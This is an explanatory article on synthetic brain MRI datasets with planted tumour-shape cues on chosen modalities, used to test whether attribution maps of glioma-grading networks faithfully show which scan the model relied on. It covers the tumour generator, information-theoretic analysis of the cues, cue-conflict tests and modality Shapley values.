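# Synthetic multi-modal MRI datasets with planted modality cues as a test of attribution methods

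## What an attribution map claims about a model that reads several MRI scans

An attribution map assigns each pixel of an input image (or each voxel, if the image is three-dimensional) a score meant to show how much it contributed to a model's prediction. It is also called a saliency map or heatmap, and software usually displays the scores as a colour overlay on the image. In medical imaging, the model is typically a neural network that assigns a diagnosis to a scan, and the map should let a doctor see what the diagnosis is based on.

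Researchers rarely measure whether attribution maps are correct. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies of such maps on volumetric scans and found only four that assessed the maps' quality quantitatively. One obstacle is that a network trained on real scans learns its own way to distinguish the classes, so researchers have no record of which pixels it used.

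One way around this is to make synthetic scans in which a feature the researchers chose reveals the label, train a network on them, and check whether the maps highlight that feature. The main example for brain MRI comes from two papers by one group: *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* by Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), and *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* by Jin, Li and colleagues (2022).

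### Four pictures of one tumour

An MRI scanner can picture the same slice of a head in several ways. Changing the timing of its radio pulses changes which tissues come out bright, and each such setting is a pulse sequence. Jin and colleagues call each resulting kind of image a modality. (Elsewhere in radiology "multimodal" often means images combined with text or health records, which is how Alfattni (2026) uses the word in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*.)

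*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the four MRI modalities that matter for brain tumours. T1 shows anatomy. T1C is a T1 scan taken after injecting a gadolinium contrast agent. Healthy brain vessels keep the agent in the blood, but it leaks out where a tumour has broken down the vessels' barrier, and the tissue there appears bright, which radiologists call enhancement. T2 is sensitive to water, so it shows swelling. FLAIR resembles T2 but suppresses the signal of free fluid, so swelling around a tumour stands out from the brain's fluid-filled spaces.

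Gliomas are tumours that arise from glial cells, the brain's supporting cells. Doctors grade them by how aggressive they are, and the grade affects both treatment and prognosis. *Evaluation of glial tumors* (Campos, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual convention of calling grade 2 low-grade and grades 3 and 4 high-grade. A pathologist determines the grade by examining tissue, but getting the tissue requires surgery or a needle biopsy of the brain, so a reliable way to grade gliomas from MRI alone would be useful. The table shows the typical appearances described in *Diagnostic imaging and emerging image-guided neurointervention in brain tumors* (Alam, Messer and colleagues, 2026), with glioblastoma, a grade 4 tumour, representing high-grade gliomas.

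| Modality | Glioblastoma | Low-grade glioma |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Dark mass | Dark lesion |
| T1C | Thick, irregular bright ring around a dark, dead core | Little or no enhancement |
| T2 and FLAIR | Bright swelling around the mass | Bright lesion, without much swelling around it |

Real tumours don't always follow the table. Campos and colleagues compared the scans of 178 patients with the pathologists' grades and found that 94% of the high-grade tumours enhanced. But many low-grade tumours enhance too. Campos and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the share at about a third. The share in their own sample seems to have been higher. They print 60% as the specificity of enhancement, but that figure fits their others only if it is the share of low-grade tumours that enhanced. Dividing tumours into low and high grade is also a simplification. Since 2016 the World Health Organization's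 classification has used genetic markers as well as the tissue's appearance, and the 2021 edition gave the markers a larger role. Alam and colleagues call "low-grade glioma" a useful but imprecise term.

Shape is another clue to a glioma's grade, since high-grade tumours tend to be irregular. In *Classification of the glioma grading using radiomics analysis*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed 468 measurements for each of 285 patients in BraTS, a public collection of glioma scans with expert-checked tumour outlines, and used an algorithm to pick the few that best separated the grades. The most valuable was how far the tumour departs from a perfect sphere.

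### How a network mixes the scans

Jin and colleagues had their networks classify cases as lower-grade or high-grade from all four modalities at once, using input-level fusion. Each patient's scans are aligned, so a given pixel position marks the same spot in the brain on every scan. They enter the network as a stack, like the red, green and blue layers of a colour photograph. The stack measures 4 × 240 × 240 × 155 voxels for real patients and 4 × 256 × 256 pixels for the synthetic dataset, which consists of flat slices.

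The first layer of the network then adds the modalities together. The layer consists of many small filters, and filter k computes, at each position p,

zₖ(p) = bₖ + Σₘ Σₛ wₖₘ(s) · xₘ(p + s)

where xₘ is the scan in modality m, s runs over a small neighbourhood of pixels, and the weights w and the constant b are numbers that the network learned in training. The sum over m is the important part. Take a filter that looks at a single pixel and gives T1C and FLAIR a weight of 0.5 each. A pixel with brightness 0.8 on T1C and 0.2 on FLAIR produces 0.5. So does a pixel with 0.2 on T1C and 0.8 on FLAIR. Other filters with other weights may keep the two cases apart, so the network does not necessarily lose the information, but from this layer onward nothing in the network carries the label "T1C" or "FLAIR".

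Other designs combine the modalities later. In feature-level fusion, each modality has its own branch of the network and the branches meet at a deeper layer, as in the knee MRI model that Jin and colleagues also tested. Decision-level fusion combines the modalities only at the prediction. The brain tumour networks use early fusion, which affects their attribution maps considerably.

### Three ways to compute a map

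Jin and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods, of which they class nine as gradient-based, six as perturbation-based and one as activation-based. All are post hoc, meaning that they probe an already trained network from outside or trace signals through it.

The plainest gradient method is simply called Gradient. Write S for the network's score for "high-grade". For every pixel in every modality, the method asks how fast S would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, which is the derivative ∂S/∂xₘ(p). By the chain rule,

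∂S/∂xₘ(p) = Σₖ Σₛ wₖₘ(s) · ∂S/∂zₖ(p − s)

The derivative on the far right is the same for all four modalities. The T1C map differs from the FLAIR map because the signal passes back to the input through different first-layer weights wₖₘ. The method therefore yields a separate map for each scan, but all four are filtered versions of one signal.

Gradients have a known weakness called saturation. When the evidence for "high-grade" is already overwhelming, slightly changing any one pixel barely affects the network's output, so pixels that matter get scores near zero. Integrated Gradients addresses this by accumulating gradients along a straight line from a neutral image, usually a blank one, to the real scan. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the scan and its output for the neutral image. DeepLIFT also addresses saturation, but with a single backward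 pass. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several slightly noisy copies of the image, and Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution change the rule for passing signals backward through the network.

Perturbation methods alter the input and measure how the network's output changes. Occlusion covers a patch of the image, runs the network again and records how far the score moves. Jin and colleagues slid the patch over one modality at a time and filled it with random values that had the same average and spread as the rest of that scan. If covering a patch of T1C sharply lowers the score for "high-grade" but covering the same patch of FLAIR doesn't change it, the map marks that patch as important in T1C but not in FLAIR. Feature Ablation does the same with irregular segments of the image instead of a sliding window. LIME fits a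 simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the scan. Shapley Value Sampling, which uses an idea from cooperative game theory, switches features on and off in many combinations and averages what each one adds to the score.

Grad-CAM, the one activation-based method, works from the inside. It takes a late layer of the network, where each filter k has produced a small grid of activations Aₖ. It weights each grid by αₖ, the average gradient of the score with respect to that grid, then adds the grids up and discards negative values:

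map(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(p))

Finally it stretches the result to the size of the scan. (Jin and colleagues, in the *Guidelines* paper, file Grad-CAM under the gradient methods because of those weights. The computation is the same.)

This formula has no m because the activations come from a layer far beyond the point where the modalities were added together. Grad-CAM therefore produces one map for all four scans, which Jin and colleagues copied onto every modality to compare it with the other methods. Such a map can correctly show where in the brain the network found its evidence, but it cannot show whether the network relied on T1C or FLAIR. Two perturbation methods, Kernel SHAP and Feature Permutation, also produced a single map in their tests.

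The map is also coarse. In an example from Bhati and colleagues, the network takes a volume 128 voxels wide and halves each dimension four times, leaving a grid 8 cells wide. Each cell covers about 4 cubic centimetres of brain at ordinary MRI resolution.

Grad-CAM remains popular despite this. It or a close variant appears in 21 of the 32 studies in their review. *SMILE* (2026), which proposes a network with built-in explanations, notes that work on multi-modal medical models still mostly explains them after the fact, often with classic methods.

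### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jin and colleagues use "faithfulness" ("truthfulness" in the *Guidelines* paper) to mean how accurately an explanation, such as a heatmap, reflects the model's decision process. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what a human expert already believes about the task.

The two are easy to confuse in practice. One neurosurgeon in their user study said that "90% of my time (interpreting the MRI) is on the T1C". A participant gave 75 out of 100 to a map that picked out the tumour very well on FLAIR, and withheld the rest because they thought the map should have prioritised T1C. That is a sensible view of how to read a brain scan, but it is not evidence of whether the network relied on FLAIR.

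Jin and colleagues observed that doctors tended to assume the maps were faithful, and accepted or rejected the network's advice according to whether the map looked reasonable. If the map is unfaithful, a doctor may reject a correct diagnosis because the map looks unreasonable, or accept a wrong one because the map looks convincing. Jin and colleagues therefore insist that a method should pass a test of faithfulness before anyone asks whether its maps are plausible.

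Datasets such as BraTS supply a radiologist's tumour outline for every patient, but the outline is the wrong reference for that test because a network may rely on evidence outside the tumour. Suppose that a network has learned to grade gliomas by the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers deep in the brain. Glioblastomas often press hard on their surroundings and low-grade gliomas mostly do not, so a squashed ventricle is a fair clue to grade. A perfectly faithful map of this network would highlight the ventricles and fail the test, since almost none of the highlighted area would fall inside the tumour outline. A crude program that highlights whatever is brightest on FLAIR, with no access to the network, would probably cover much of the tumour and pass.

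So a low score against the tumour outline may mean that the map is wrong or that the network uses something other than the tumour, and the score doesn't show which. Bhati and colleagues accordingly treat agreement with a lesion mask as a measure of localisation only. The BraTS outline is also the same on all four scans, so it doesn't show which scan the network relied on, even when the network does use the tumour.

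A common alternative is to delete pixels in the order of their scores and measure how quickly the network's accuracy falls. Jin and colleagues ran that test too. It needs no outline, but a scan with deleted pixels is unlike the scans the network was trained on, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. The test also ranks methods against one another, or against random deletion, without showing what the correct map is.

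### Planting the answer

Synthetic data can supply one, or something close to it. The *Guidelines* paper argues that if researchers control which features a model learns to use, those features are the rationale an explanation should recover. In a set of artificial scans, for example, the tumour on T1C might be round whenever the label is "low-grade" and irregular whenever it is "high-grade", while nothing on the other three scans varies with the label. A network that grades new scans of this kind correctly must be using the tumour on T1C, because nothing else in the scans indicates the grade. A faithful map should show high attribution on that tumour and low attribution on T1, T2 and FLAIR.

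The argument holds only if the dataset's makers removed every other feature that predicts the label, including ones they did not think of. It is also weaker when two modalities carry the cue. In Jin and colleagues' dataset, the tumour's shape always matches the label on T1C and matches it with 70% probability on FLAIR, so a network could learn from either scan or both. A separate test is needed to show whether the network uses a planted cue.

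Machine-learning researchers would call the planted cue a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is meant to be about. Unlike familiar medical shortcuts, such as a mark left by a particular scanner, tumour shape is related to disease, and Jin and colleagues chose it based on the study by Cho and colleagues. The artificial part is the tie between shape and modality. In a patient, all four scans show the same tumour. Its outline can differ between T1C and FLAIR because they show different tissue, but there is no medical reason for shape to predict the label perfectly on T1C and be wrong 30% of the time on FLAIR. A network that learns to use the shape on T1C and ignore FLAIR has learned a rule that Jin and colleagues built into the data.

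The choice of cue also affects which faults the test can detect. A method that highlights tumours regardless of what the network does would miss a scanner mark in the corner of an image, well away from the tumour. If the cue is instead the shape of the tumour, the same method would highlight the right place on every scan, and only its highlighting on the wrong modalities would reveal the fault.

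## How the synthetic brain tumour dataset is built

Jin and colleagues used an existing image generator that adds artificial tumours to scans of healthy brains. Kim, Kim and Park described it in *Synthesis of Brain Tumor MR Images for Learning Data Augmentation* (2020).

Kim and colleagues wanted more training images for networks that outline tumours. Annotated scans of patients are scarce, but healthy scans are much easier to get. The Human Connectome Project had scans of 1,206 healthy volunteers, more than four times as many people as the BraTS tumour dataset had at the time. A generator that needs only a healthy scan and a few numbers can produce many different tumours, and the rest of the brain stays real.

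### From five numbers to a tumour

The user describes a tumour by the two coordinates of its centre and the radii r₁, r₂ and r₃ of three circles around it, from largest to smallest. The outer ring stands for swollen tissue, the middle ring for enhancing tumour and the inner disc for the dead or non-enhancing core.

To get training examples, Kim and colleagues reduced real tumours to circles of this kind. They chose the radii so that each ring covers the same area as the matching part of the tumour. If the core, the enhancing part and the swelling have areas C, E and S, then

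r₃ = √(C/π), r₂ = √((C + E)/π), r₁ = √((C + E + S)/π)

A tumour with a core of 300 pixels, 600 pixels of enhancing tissue and 1,500 pixels of swelling becomes circles with radii of about 10, 17 and 28 pixels. The circles preserve the tumour's position and the size of each part, but not its shape.

Three networks then turn the circles back into a tumour. The first takes the largest circle and the silhouette of the healthy brain, and produces the tumour's outer edge. The second takes the circles and that outline, and divides the interior into swelling, enhancing tumour and core. Kim and colleagues call these parts "grades", a use unrelated to low-grade and high-grade tumours. Both networks were trained to reproduce the outlines and parts of real tumours from their circles, with a penalty equal to the sum of absolute pixel differences.

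The third network paints the tumour. The program blanks out the outlined region in all four modalities of the healthy scan, and the network fills the hole:

X̂ = G(X · (1 − m), g)

Here X is the healthy four-modality slice, m is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, g is the map of the tumour's parts, and X̂ is the finished slice. Kim and colleagues trained this network on patients' scans by blanking out the real tumour and having the network restore it.

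The painting network's training combined three penalties, or losses. The pixel loss is the absolute difference between the painted image and the real one. The content loss compares the outputs of an early layer of VGG-19, a standard image-recognition network, for the two images, which makes it more sensitive to texture. The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator, another network that learns to tell real tumours from painted ones while the painting network learns to fool it. Together, the two form a generative adversarial network, or GAN. With the pixel loss alone, the painted tumours were blurry. Adding the adversarial loss produced a lattice pattern, and adding the content loss as well removed both faults.

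To produce a set of images, the program repeats these steps:

1. Take a healthy slice, 256 pixels on each side, in all four modalities.
2. Draw both coordinates of the centre at random between 80 and 160.
3. Draw three radii at random between 0 and 40 pixels and sort them by size.
4. Generate the outline and the map of the tumour's parts.
5. If any of the outline lies outside the brain, discard the attempt and start again. Otherwise, paint the tumour and keep the image.

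### How realistic the tumours are

Kim and colleagues trained the generator on 12,540 slices from 190 BraTS patients, whom they picked by eye because their tumours were clearly visible. They then tested whether the artificial tumours were useful for training another network to outline real ones. They measured success with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap.

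| Training images | Whole tumour | Enhancing part |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real | 0.723 | 0.346 |
| 5,000 real and 7,500 synthetic | 0.737 | 0.390 |
| 12,500 real | 0.743 | 0.463 |

The synthetic slices gave most of the benefit of extra real ones for finding the whole tumour, but well under half for finding the enhancing part. T1C is used to show enhancement, so the generator seems to do less well on the most important feature of the modality that Jin and colleagues made decisive. This is a weakness if the aim is to imitate real patients' scans, but it matters less for an attribution test, where the images only need to contain a known cue that a network can learn.

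Kim and colleagues acknowledge two other departures from real disease. The generator places tumours without regard to where real gliomas grow, and the surrounding brain doesn't deform to make room for them. The lack of deformation helps an attribution test. The ventricles keep their healthy shape whatever the tumour looks like, so a network can't use them to predict the grade.

### Tying shape to the label

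Jin and colleagues first described their dataset in a workshop paper, *One Map Does Not Fit All* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2021). The dataset has two classes of artificial tumour, round ones that represent low-grade gliomas and irregular ones that represent high-grade gliomas. The chance that the shape on a scan matches the label, called the alignment probability, is 100% for T1C and 70% for FLAIR. T1 and T2 should contain nothing that distinguishes the classes. The idea of varying this probability comes from an experiment in which Been Kim and colleagues put captions of varying reliability on photographs.

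The two classes are equally common. A set of 1,000 images would therefore contain, on average:

| Label | Shape on T1C | Shape on FLAIR | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-grade | Round | Round | 350 |
| Low-grade | Round | Irregular | 150 |
| High-grade | Irregular | Irregular | 350 |
| High-grade | Irregular | Round | 150 |

In 700 of the images, T1C and FLAIR agree. In the other 300 they conflict, and T1C is right every time.

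A single run of the generator that Kim and colleagues designed can't produce one of those 300 images, because the painting network uses one map of the tumour for all four modalities and so gives it the same shape on every scan. To get a round tumour on T1C and an irregular one on FLAIR, Jin and colleagues could have run the generator twice on the same healthy slice and taken one modality from each result, but they do not describe how they did it.

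There is also no setting for roundness. The five numbers set the tumour's position and the size of its parts, and the outline network generates the shape from the largest circle and the silhouette of the brain. The outline stayed the same when Kim and colleagues changed only the inner circles, but it changed when they moved all the circles to another part of the brain. Jin and colleagues could have made round tumours by skipping the outline network and using the circle itself as the outline, but the papers don't say whether they did.

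### How much each scan reveals

Information theory gives a way to compare the two cues. Before anyone looks at the scans, the label is equally likely to be "low-grade" or "high-grade", an uncertainty of 1 bit. If a scan shows the correct shape with probability p, seeing that shape reduces the uncertainty by

I(p) = 1 + p · log₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. For T1C, p is 1 and the formula gives 1 bit, so the shape on T1C settles the label completely. (The term 0 · log₂(0) counts as zero.) For FLAIR, p is 0.7:

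I(0.7) = 1 − 0.360 − 0.521 ≈ 0.12 bits

An observer who saw only FLAIR would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, but FLAIR would remove only about an eighth of the uncertainty.

The two amounts don't add up to 1.12 bits because the shape on T1C already determines the label. All 500 images with a round tumour on T1C are low-grade, whether the tumour on FLAIR is round or irregular. FLAIR therefore contains information about the label by itself, but adds none once the shape on T1C is known.

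This holds for an observer who can always tell which shape T1C shows. A network may not always be able to, and then FLAIR can help. Suppose a blurry tumour on T1C leaves a 60% chance that the label is "low-grade", and the FLAIR tumour is irregular. The odds for "low-grade" fall from 0.6/0.4 to (0.6 × 0.3)/(0.4 × 0.7), or a probability of about 39%, so "high-grade" becomes the better answer. If T1C had left an 80% chance, the same FLAIR image would have reduced it to 63% and the answer would have stayed the same. If FLAIR's errors are unrelated to how clear the T1C image is, FLAIR should change the answer only when confidence from T1C is below 70%. Training may therefore reward a network slightly for using FLAIR, even though the labels can be predicted perfectly without it.

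### The classifier

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a DenseNet121 on the synthetic slices, which means they continued training a network that had already learned to classify other images. DenseNet121 is a standard image classifier with 121 layers, in which each layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block.

For training details, they refer to their procedure for real scans. It used batches of four images and a learning rate of 0.0005, with a separate validation set to decide when to stop.

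The trained network classified 95.70% of the test images correctly, with a spread of 0.06 percentage points. The test images had the same alignment probabilities as the training images. The synthetic classes are balanced, so a network that had learned nothing would score about 50%. The real scans in BraTS 2020 are imbalanced, with 293 high-grade and 76 low-grade cases, so always predicting "high-grade" would be right 79% of the time. The networks that Jin and colleagues trained on those scans averaged 88%.

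If T1 and T2 really are uninformative, the network must be using T1C to reach 95.70% accuracy, because a network that ignored T1C could not do better than about 70%. In a set of 1,000 images, the two modalities would conflict in 300. Even if the network got the other 700 right, it would need to give the answer that matches T1C in at least 257 of the 300 conflicts, or about 86%, to reach 957 correct answers.

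The network could still be using FLAIR to some extent, for instance when the shape on T1C is hard to make out. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a cue-conflict test, on images in which the two modalities always disagree. The shape on T1C is supposed to indicate the correct label every time, so the errors mean that either the network did not learn the rule perfectly or some of the generator's round and irregular tumours look alike.

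### Gaps in the description

The published accounts differ on what separates the two classes. Jin and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that they controlled both the shape of the tumour and the coarseness of its texture, but they mention only shape in their two 2022 papers. All three papers report the same classifier accuracy to two decimal places, which suggests that the dataset and the network did not change and that the later description leaves out a cue.

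The difference affects what a correct attribution map should look like. The evidence that a tumour is round or irregular lies along its edge and partly in the healthy tissue just outside it, while the evidence about texture is in the interior. A network could classify the images by texture alone, and a faithful map would then highlight the interior of the tumour.

It is also unclear how Jin and colleagues controlled the texture, and the generator has no setting for that either. The closest settings are the two inner radii, which determine how much of the tumour is swelling, enhancing tissue or core. If those radii differed between the classes, the amount of enhancement would be another cue on T1C.

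The main text of the papers doesn't give the number of images, but a statistical test in the *Guidelines* paper sets a lower limit. Jin and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods with a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each case and checks whether the rankings are consistent. With sixteen methods, the test statistic cannot be more than 15 times the number of cases. They report a value of 1,540.6, so they must have scored at least 103 cases. The real number could be far higher, and this limit covers only the images they used for testing. The code is public. In *Generating post-hoc explanation from deep neural networks for multi-modal medical image analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in detail how they produced the attribution maps, but not how they produced the dataset.

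A more serious gap is that the *Guidelines* paper doesn't explain how Jin and colleagues designed T1 and T2 not to contain features that distinguish the classes. The 2021 paper gives these modalities a weight of 0. That cannot mean an alignment probability of 0%, because a scan that always shows the wrong shape reveals the label as reliably as one that always shows the right shape (I(0) and I(1) are both 1 bit). An uninformative scan needs an alignment probability of 50%, a tumour that looks the same in both classes, or no tumour. The last option seems unlikely, since the images for the cue-conflict test show tumours on all four modalities.

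Even if the tumour shapes on T1 and T2 are random, those scans might still carry some information about the label. Suppose the round tumours are plain circles and the irregular ones come from the outline network. That network learned from real tumours, which never extend beyond the brain, so it would tend to bend an outline inward near the brain's edge. A circle in the same place would extend past the edge, and the program would reject it. The remaining round tumours would then be smaller or closer to the centre of the brain, on average, than the irregular ones. If the tumour has the same position and size on T1 and T2 as on T1C, its position and size on those scans would be correlated with the label.

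This is only a possibility. Researchers could settle it by training a classifier on T1 and T2 alone and seeing whether it does better than 50%. None of the three papers reports such a check in its main text.

The source of the healthy scans is unclear. The generator needs a healthy brain in all four modalities, including T1C, which requires a contrast agent that healthy volunteers rarely receive for research. Jin and colleagues call their dataset "BraTS-based", which may refer only to the generator's training data, or the backgrounds may be tumour-free slices from BraTS patients. Ideally, each background would appear equally often with each label, so that a network could not learn to predict the label from the brain around the tumour.

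### What newer generators could improve

Most recent work on synthetic MRI uses diffusion models instead of GANs. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. *A Biophysically-Conditioned Generative Framework for 3D Brain Tumor MRI Synthesis* (Biller, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that produces whole volumes rather than slices. The user supplies a map of the brain's tissues and the tumour concentration at each voxel.

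Jin and colleagues used a DenseNet121 on two-dimensional synthetic slices but a different, three-dimensional network on the BraTS scans. When an attribution method does well on one dataset and badly on the other, the reason could be the images or the network. Synthetic volumes would have made the two tests more alike, because they could have trained the same kind of network on both datasets.

The continuous concentrations also let a tumour fade gradually into the surrounding tissue, as gliomas do, whereas the generator by Kim and colleagues gives each tumour a sharp boundary. Setting the concentrations to zero produces healthy tissue, which Biller and colleagues used to fill in missing parts of healthy brains. The results are still far from exact, with scores that correspond to a typical error of about 12% of the full brightness range for healthy tissue and 13% for tumours.

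*Spatially and Compositionally Controlled Multimodal Glioblastoma MRI Synthesis with Latent Diffusion* (2026) describes a two-stage generator. The first stage produces a map of the tumour with a chosen location, extent and composition, and the second turns the map into a matching slice in several modalities. A dataset maker could vary a tumour's outline while holding its position, size and proportions of swelling and core constant, which would address several of the gaps above. The generator still makes 2D slices, though its developers plan to extend it to volumes.

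Neither system was designed for testing attribution maps. Both use a single description of the tumour to keep the modalities consistent with one another, which makes it hard to plant a cue in only one. A dataset like Jin and colleagues' needs some images in which the modalities disagree, so anyone building one with either system would have to combine scans from separate runs or change the generator.

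Greater realism can also introduce unplanned cues. In real patients, irregular outlines and enhancement tend to occur together because both are more common in high-grade tumours. A generator trained on those patients' scans may therefore paint a brighter ring whenever the requested outline is irregular. The painting network of Kim and colleagues could do the same, because it was also trained on BraTS. Before training a classifier, the dataset's makers would need to compare the brightness, size and position of the finished tumours between the two classes, separately for each modality.

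## How researchers establish which modality the trained model uses

The synthetic dataset gives a network two clues to the label, a perfect one on T1C and a weaker one on FLAIR. If the network learned to use both, a map that highlights both tumours is correct. Jin and colleagues therefore had to find out which modality the trained network relied on before scoring the maps.

### The caption experiment

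Their dataset follows the design of an earlier experiment on photographs. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues wanted to check TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a network's predictions. To do this, they needed networks whose predictions relied on known evidence. They collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each image. A noise setting p controlled how often a random word replaced the correct caption. At p = 0 every picture of a cab carried the word "cab", while at p = 0.3 about 30% of the pictures carried a random word such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each with a different p.

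The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to see what it had learned. A network that recognised the object should still do well, and one that read the caption should fail. They called the result an "approximated ground truth".

The networks recognised cabs from the photograph at every level of caption noise, even when the training captions had always been right. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was lower in the networks trained on reliable captions and rose with the noise, so some of the networks had learned to use the word instead of the photograph. The design of the dataset would not have revealed that equally reliable captions mattered for one class and hardly at all for the other.

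TCAV's scores agreed with this reference. Attribution maps did much worse in a study with 50 people recruited online. The participants looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps and rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The study measured how people interpreted the maps, so the maps could have been incorrect, or correct but hard to read.

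High accuracy on the caption-free test shows that a network can manage without the caption, but the network may still use the caption when it is there. The test therefore only approximates which modality the network uses.

### Two test sets with opposite cues

Jin and colleagues made the two cues disagree instead of removing one. They generated two sets of test images showing tumours with no brain around them. In the T1C set, the tumour's shape on T1C always matches the label and its shape on FLAIR never does. In the FLAIR set, this is reversed. The network classified 99% of the T1C set correctly and 0% of the FLAIR set.

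They wrote that these accuracies "indicate the degree of model reliance on that modality" and set modality importance to 1 for T1C and 0 for FLAIR. T1 and T2 also received 0, but only because the dataset has no cue in them by design. The test did not measure the network's reliance on them.

The two accuracies look like separate measurements of T1C and FLAIR. With only two classes, they are not:

| Shape on T1C | Shape on FLAIR | Label in the T1C set | Label in the FLAIR set |
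|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Irregular | Low-grade | High-grade |
| Irregular | Round | High-grade | Low-grade |

Assuming that T1 and T2 look alike in both sets, the sets contain the same two kinds of image with the labels flipped. If the network is right about an image in one set, it is wrong about the same image in the other, so the two accuracies must add up to 1. The reported accuracies, 0.99 for T1C and 0 for FLAIR, add up to 0.99. The shortfall could come from rounding, or from small differences between the sets if Jin and colleagues generated them separately. Either way, the FLAIR figure adds no information to the T1C figure, and no network could score 0.9 on both sets, however heavily it relied on both modalities.

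The 0.99 shows that the shape on T1C determines the answer even when FLAIR contradicts it, but not that the network ignores FLAIR. Because the images contain no brain, the result also shows that the network doesn't need the surrounding tissue to tell the classes apart.

### What a conflict hides

Consider a network that simply adds the two cues. Let a be the cue on T1C and b the cue on FLAIR, each +1 for an irregular tumour and −1 for a round one. The network computes the score

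S = 2a + b

and answers "high-grade" if S is positive. When the cues conflict, S is 1 if the irregular tumour is on T1C and −1 if it is on FLAIR. T1C wins every time, and the conflict test gives 1 for T1C and 0 for FLAIR.

But FLAIR changes the score in every image. If S is the log-odds of "high-grade", an irregular tumour on T1C gives a probability of 95% when FLAIR agrees and 73% when it doesn't. Attribution maps explain the score, so a faithful map of this network should show some attribution on FLAIR. A network with the score 1.01a + b, which weighs the cues almost equally, would also get 1 and 0 in the conflict test, as would a network that uses only a.

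Training may favor giving FLAIR a weight of this kind. Suppose the network misreads the shape on T1C 4% of the time, roughly its error rate on ordinary test images, and reads the shape on FLAIR perfectly. If the misreadings are random, the best weight for each cue is the logarithm of its odds of being right: ln(0.96/0.04) ≈ 3.2 for T1C and ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for FLAIR. FLAIR would supply about a fifth of the total weight and still be outweighed whenever the two cues conflict. The real network may have learned something quite different, but the conflict test can't rule out this weighting.

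Researchers have debated a similar inference about photographs for years. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that standard networks usually followed the texture. Many concluded that networks recognise ordinary photographs by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues even if it depends less on that cue in normal images. They therefore suppressed one kind of information at a time. ResNet50, a common image classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture but only 28% when they disrupted local shape by shuffling small patches of the image.

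When suppressing a feature causes a large drop in accuracy, the network may have relied on that feature, or the operation may have destroyed more useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They estimated the information loss separately and compared blurring with distortion at equal levels of loss. All five convolutional networks they tested then lost more accuracy from blurring, which again suggests that the networks relied on texture.

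The same difficulty would arise with the synthetic tumours. The shape on T1C is much more informative than the shape on FLAIR, so removing T1C should lower accuracy more than removing FLAIR for that reason alone. In the example above, removing b wouldn't lower accuracy at all, although b affects every score.

Conflict tests also measure only relative preference. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Pum Jun Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that names the shape correctly in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. It has the same shape preference as a network that scores 80% and 20%, which is far more sensitive to both cues. At 99%, T1C has close to complete control of the answer, so this limitation affects only the FLAIR result, because a two-class test does not separately measure sensitivity to the less preferred cue.

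Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by making the second cue useless for the task. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired images of coloured digits with text records containing a number, and sampled the digit and the number independently. One classifier predicted the digit, another the number, and a third both. The text contains no information about the first classifier's label, so using it would not improve that classifier's predictions. In the synthetic tumour dataset, by contrast, FLAIR does predict the label, so researchers have to measure how much the model relies on it.

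### Tumours without a brain

These test images are also unlike any in the training set, where every tumour was in a brain. The network still scored 99% on them, compared with 95.70% on ordinary test images, even though FLAIR and T1C conflicted in every one.

Removing the brain may simply make shapes easier to see. The tumour's outer edge is the border of the swelling, which stands out on FLAIR but can be faint on T1C. Against a blank background, the edge on T1C would be much clearer. If so, the test strengthens the T1C cue more than the FLAIR cue, and FLAIR could matter more in ordinary scans than the test suggests. A similar trade-off arose in work on photographs. According to Pum Jun Kim and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues first considered purer images such as sketches, but these were too different from the photographs on which standard networks had trained.

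Jin and colleagues could have checked this using their ordinary test set, where the cues should conflict in about 30% of cases. If the network ignored FLAIR, its error rate would be about 4.3% whether the cues agreed or not. If FLAIR sometimes changed its decision, the errors would be concentrated in the conflicting cases. The main text of their papers gives only overall accuracy.

### The Shapley value of a modality

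For the networks trained on real scans, Jin and colleagues measured modality importance with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each modality is a player, and v(c) is what the network achieves with only the subset c of the modalities. The Shapley value of modality m is

φₘ = Σ [|c|! (M − |c| − 1)! / M!] · [v(c ∪ {m}) − v(c)]

where M is the number of modalities, |c| is the number in the subset, and the sum runs over every subset c that does not contain m, including the empty one.

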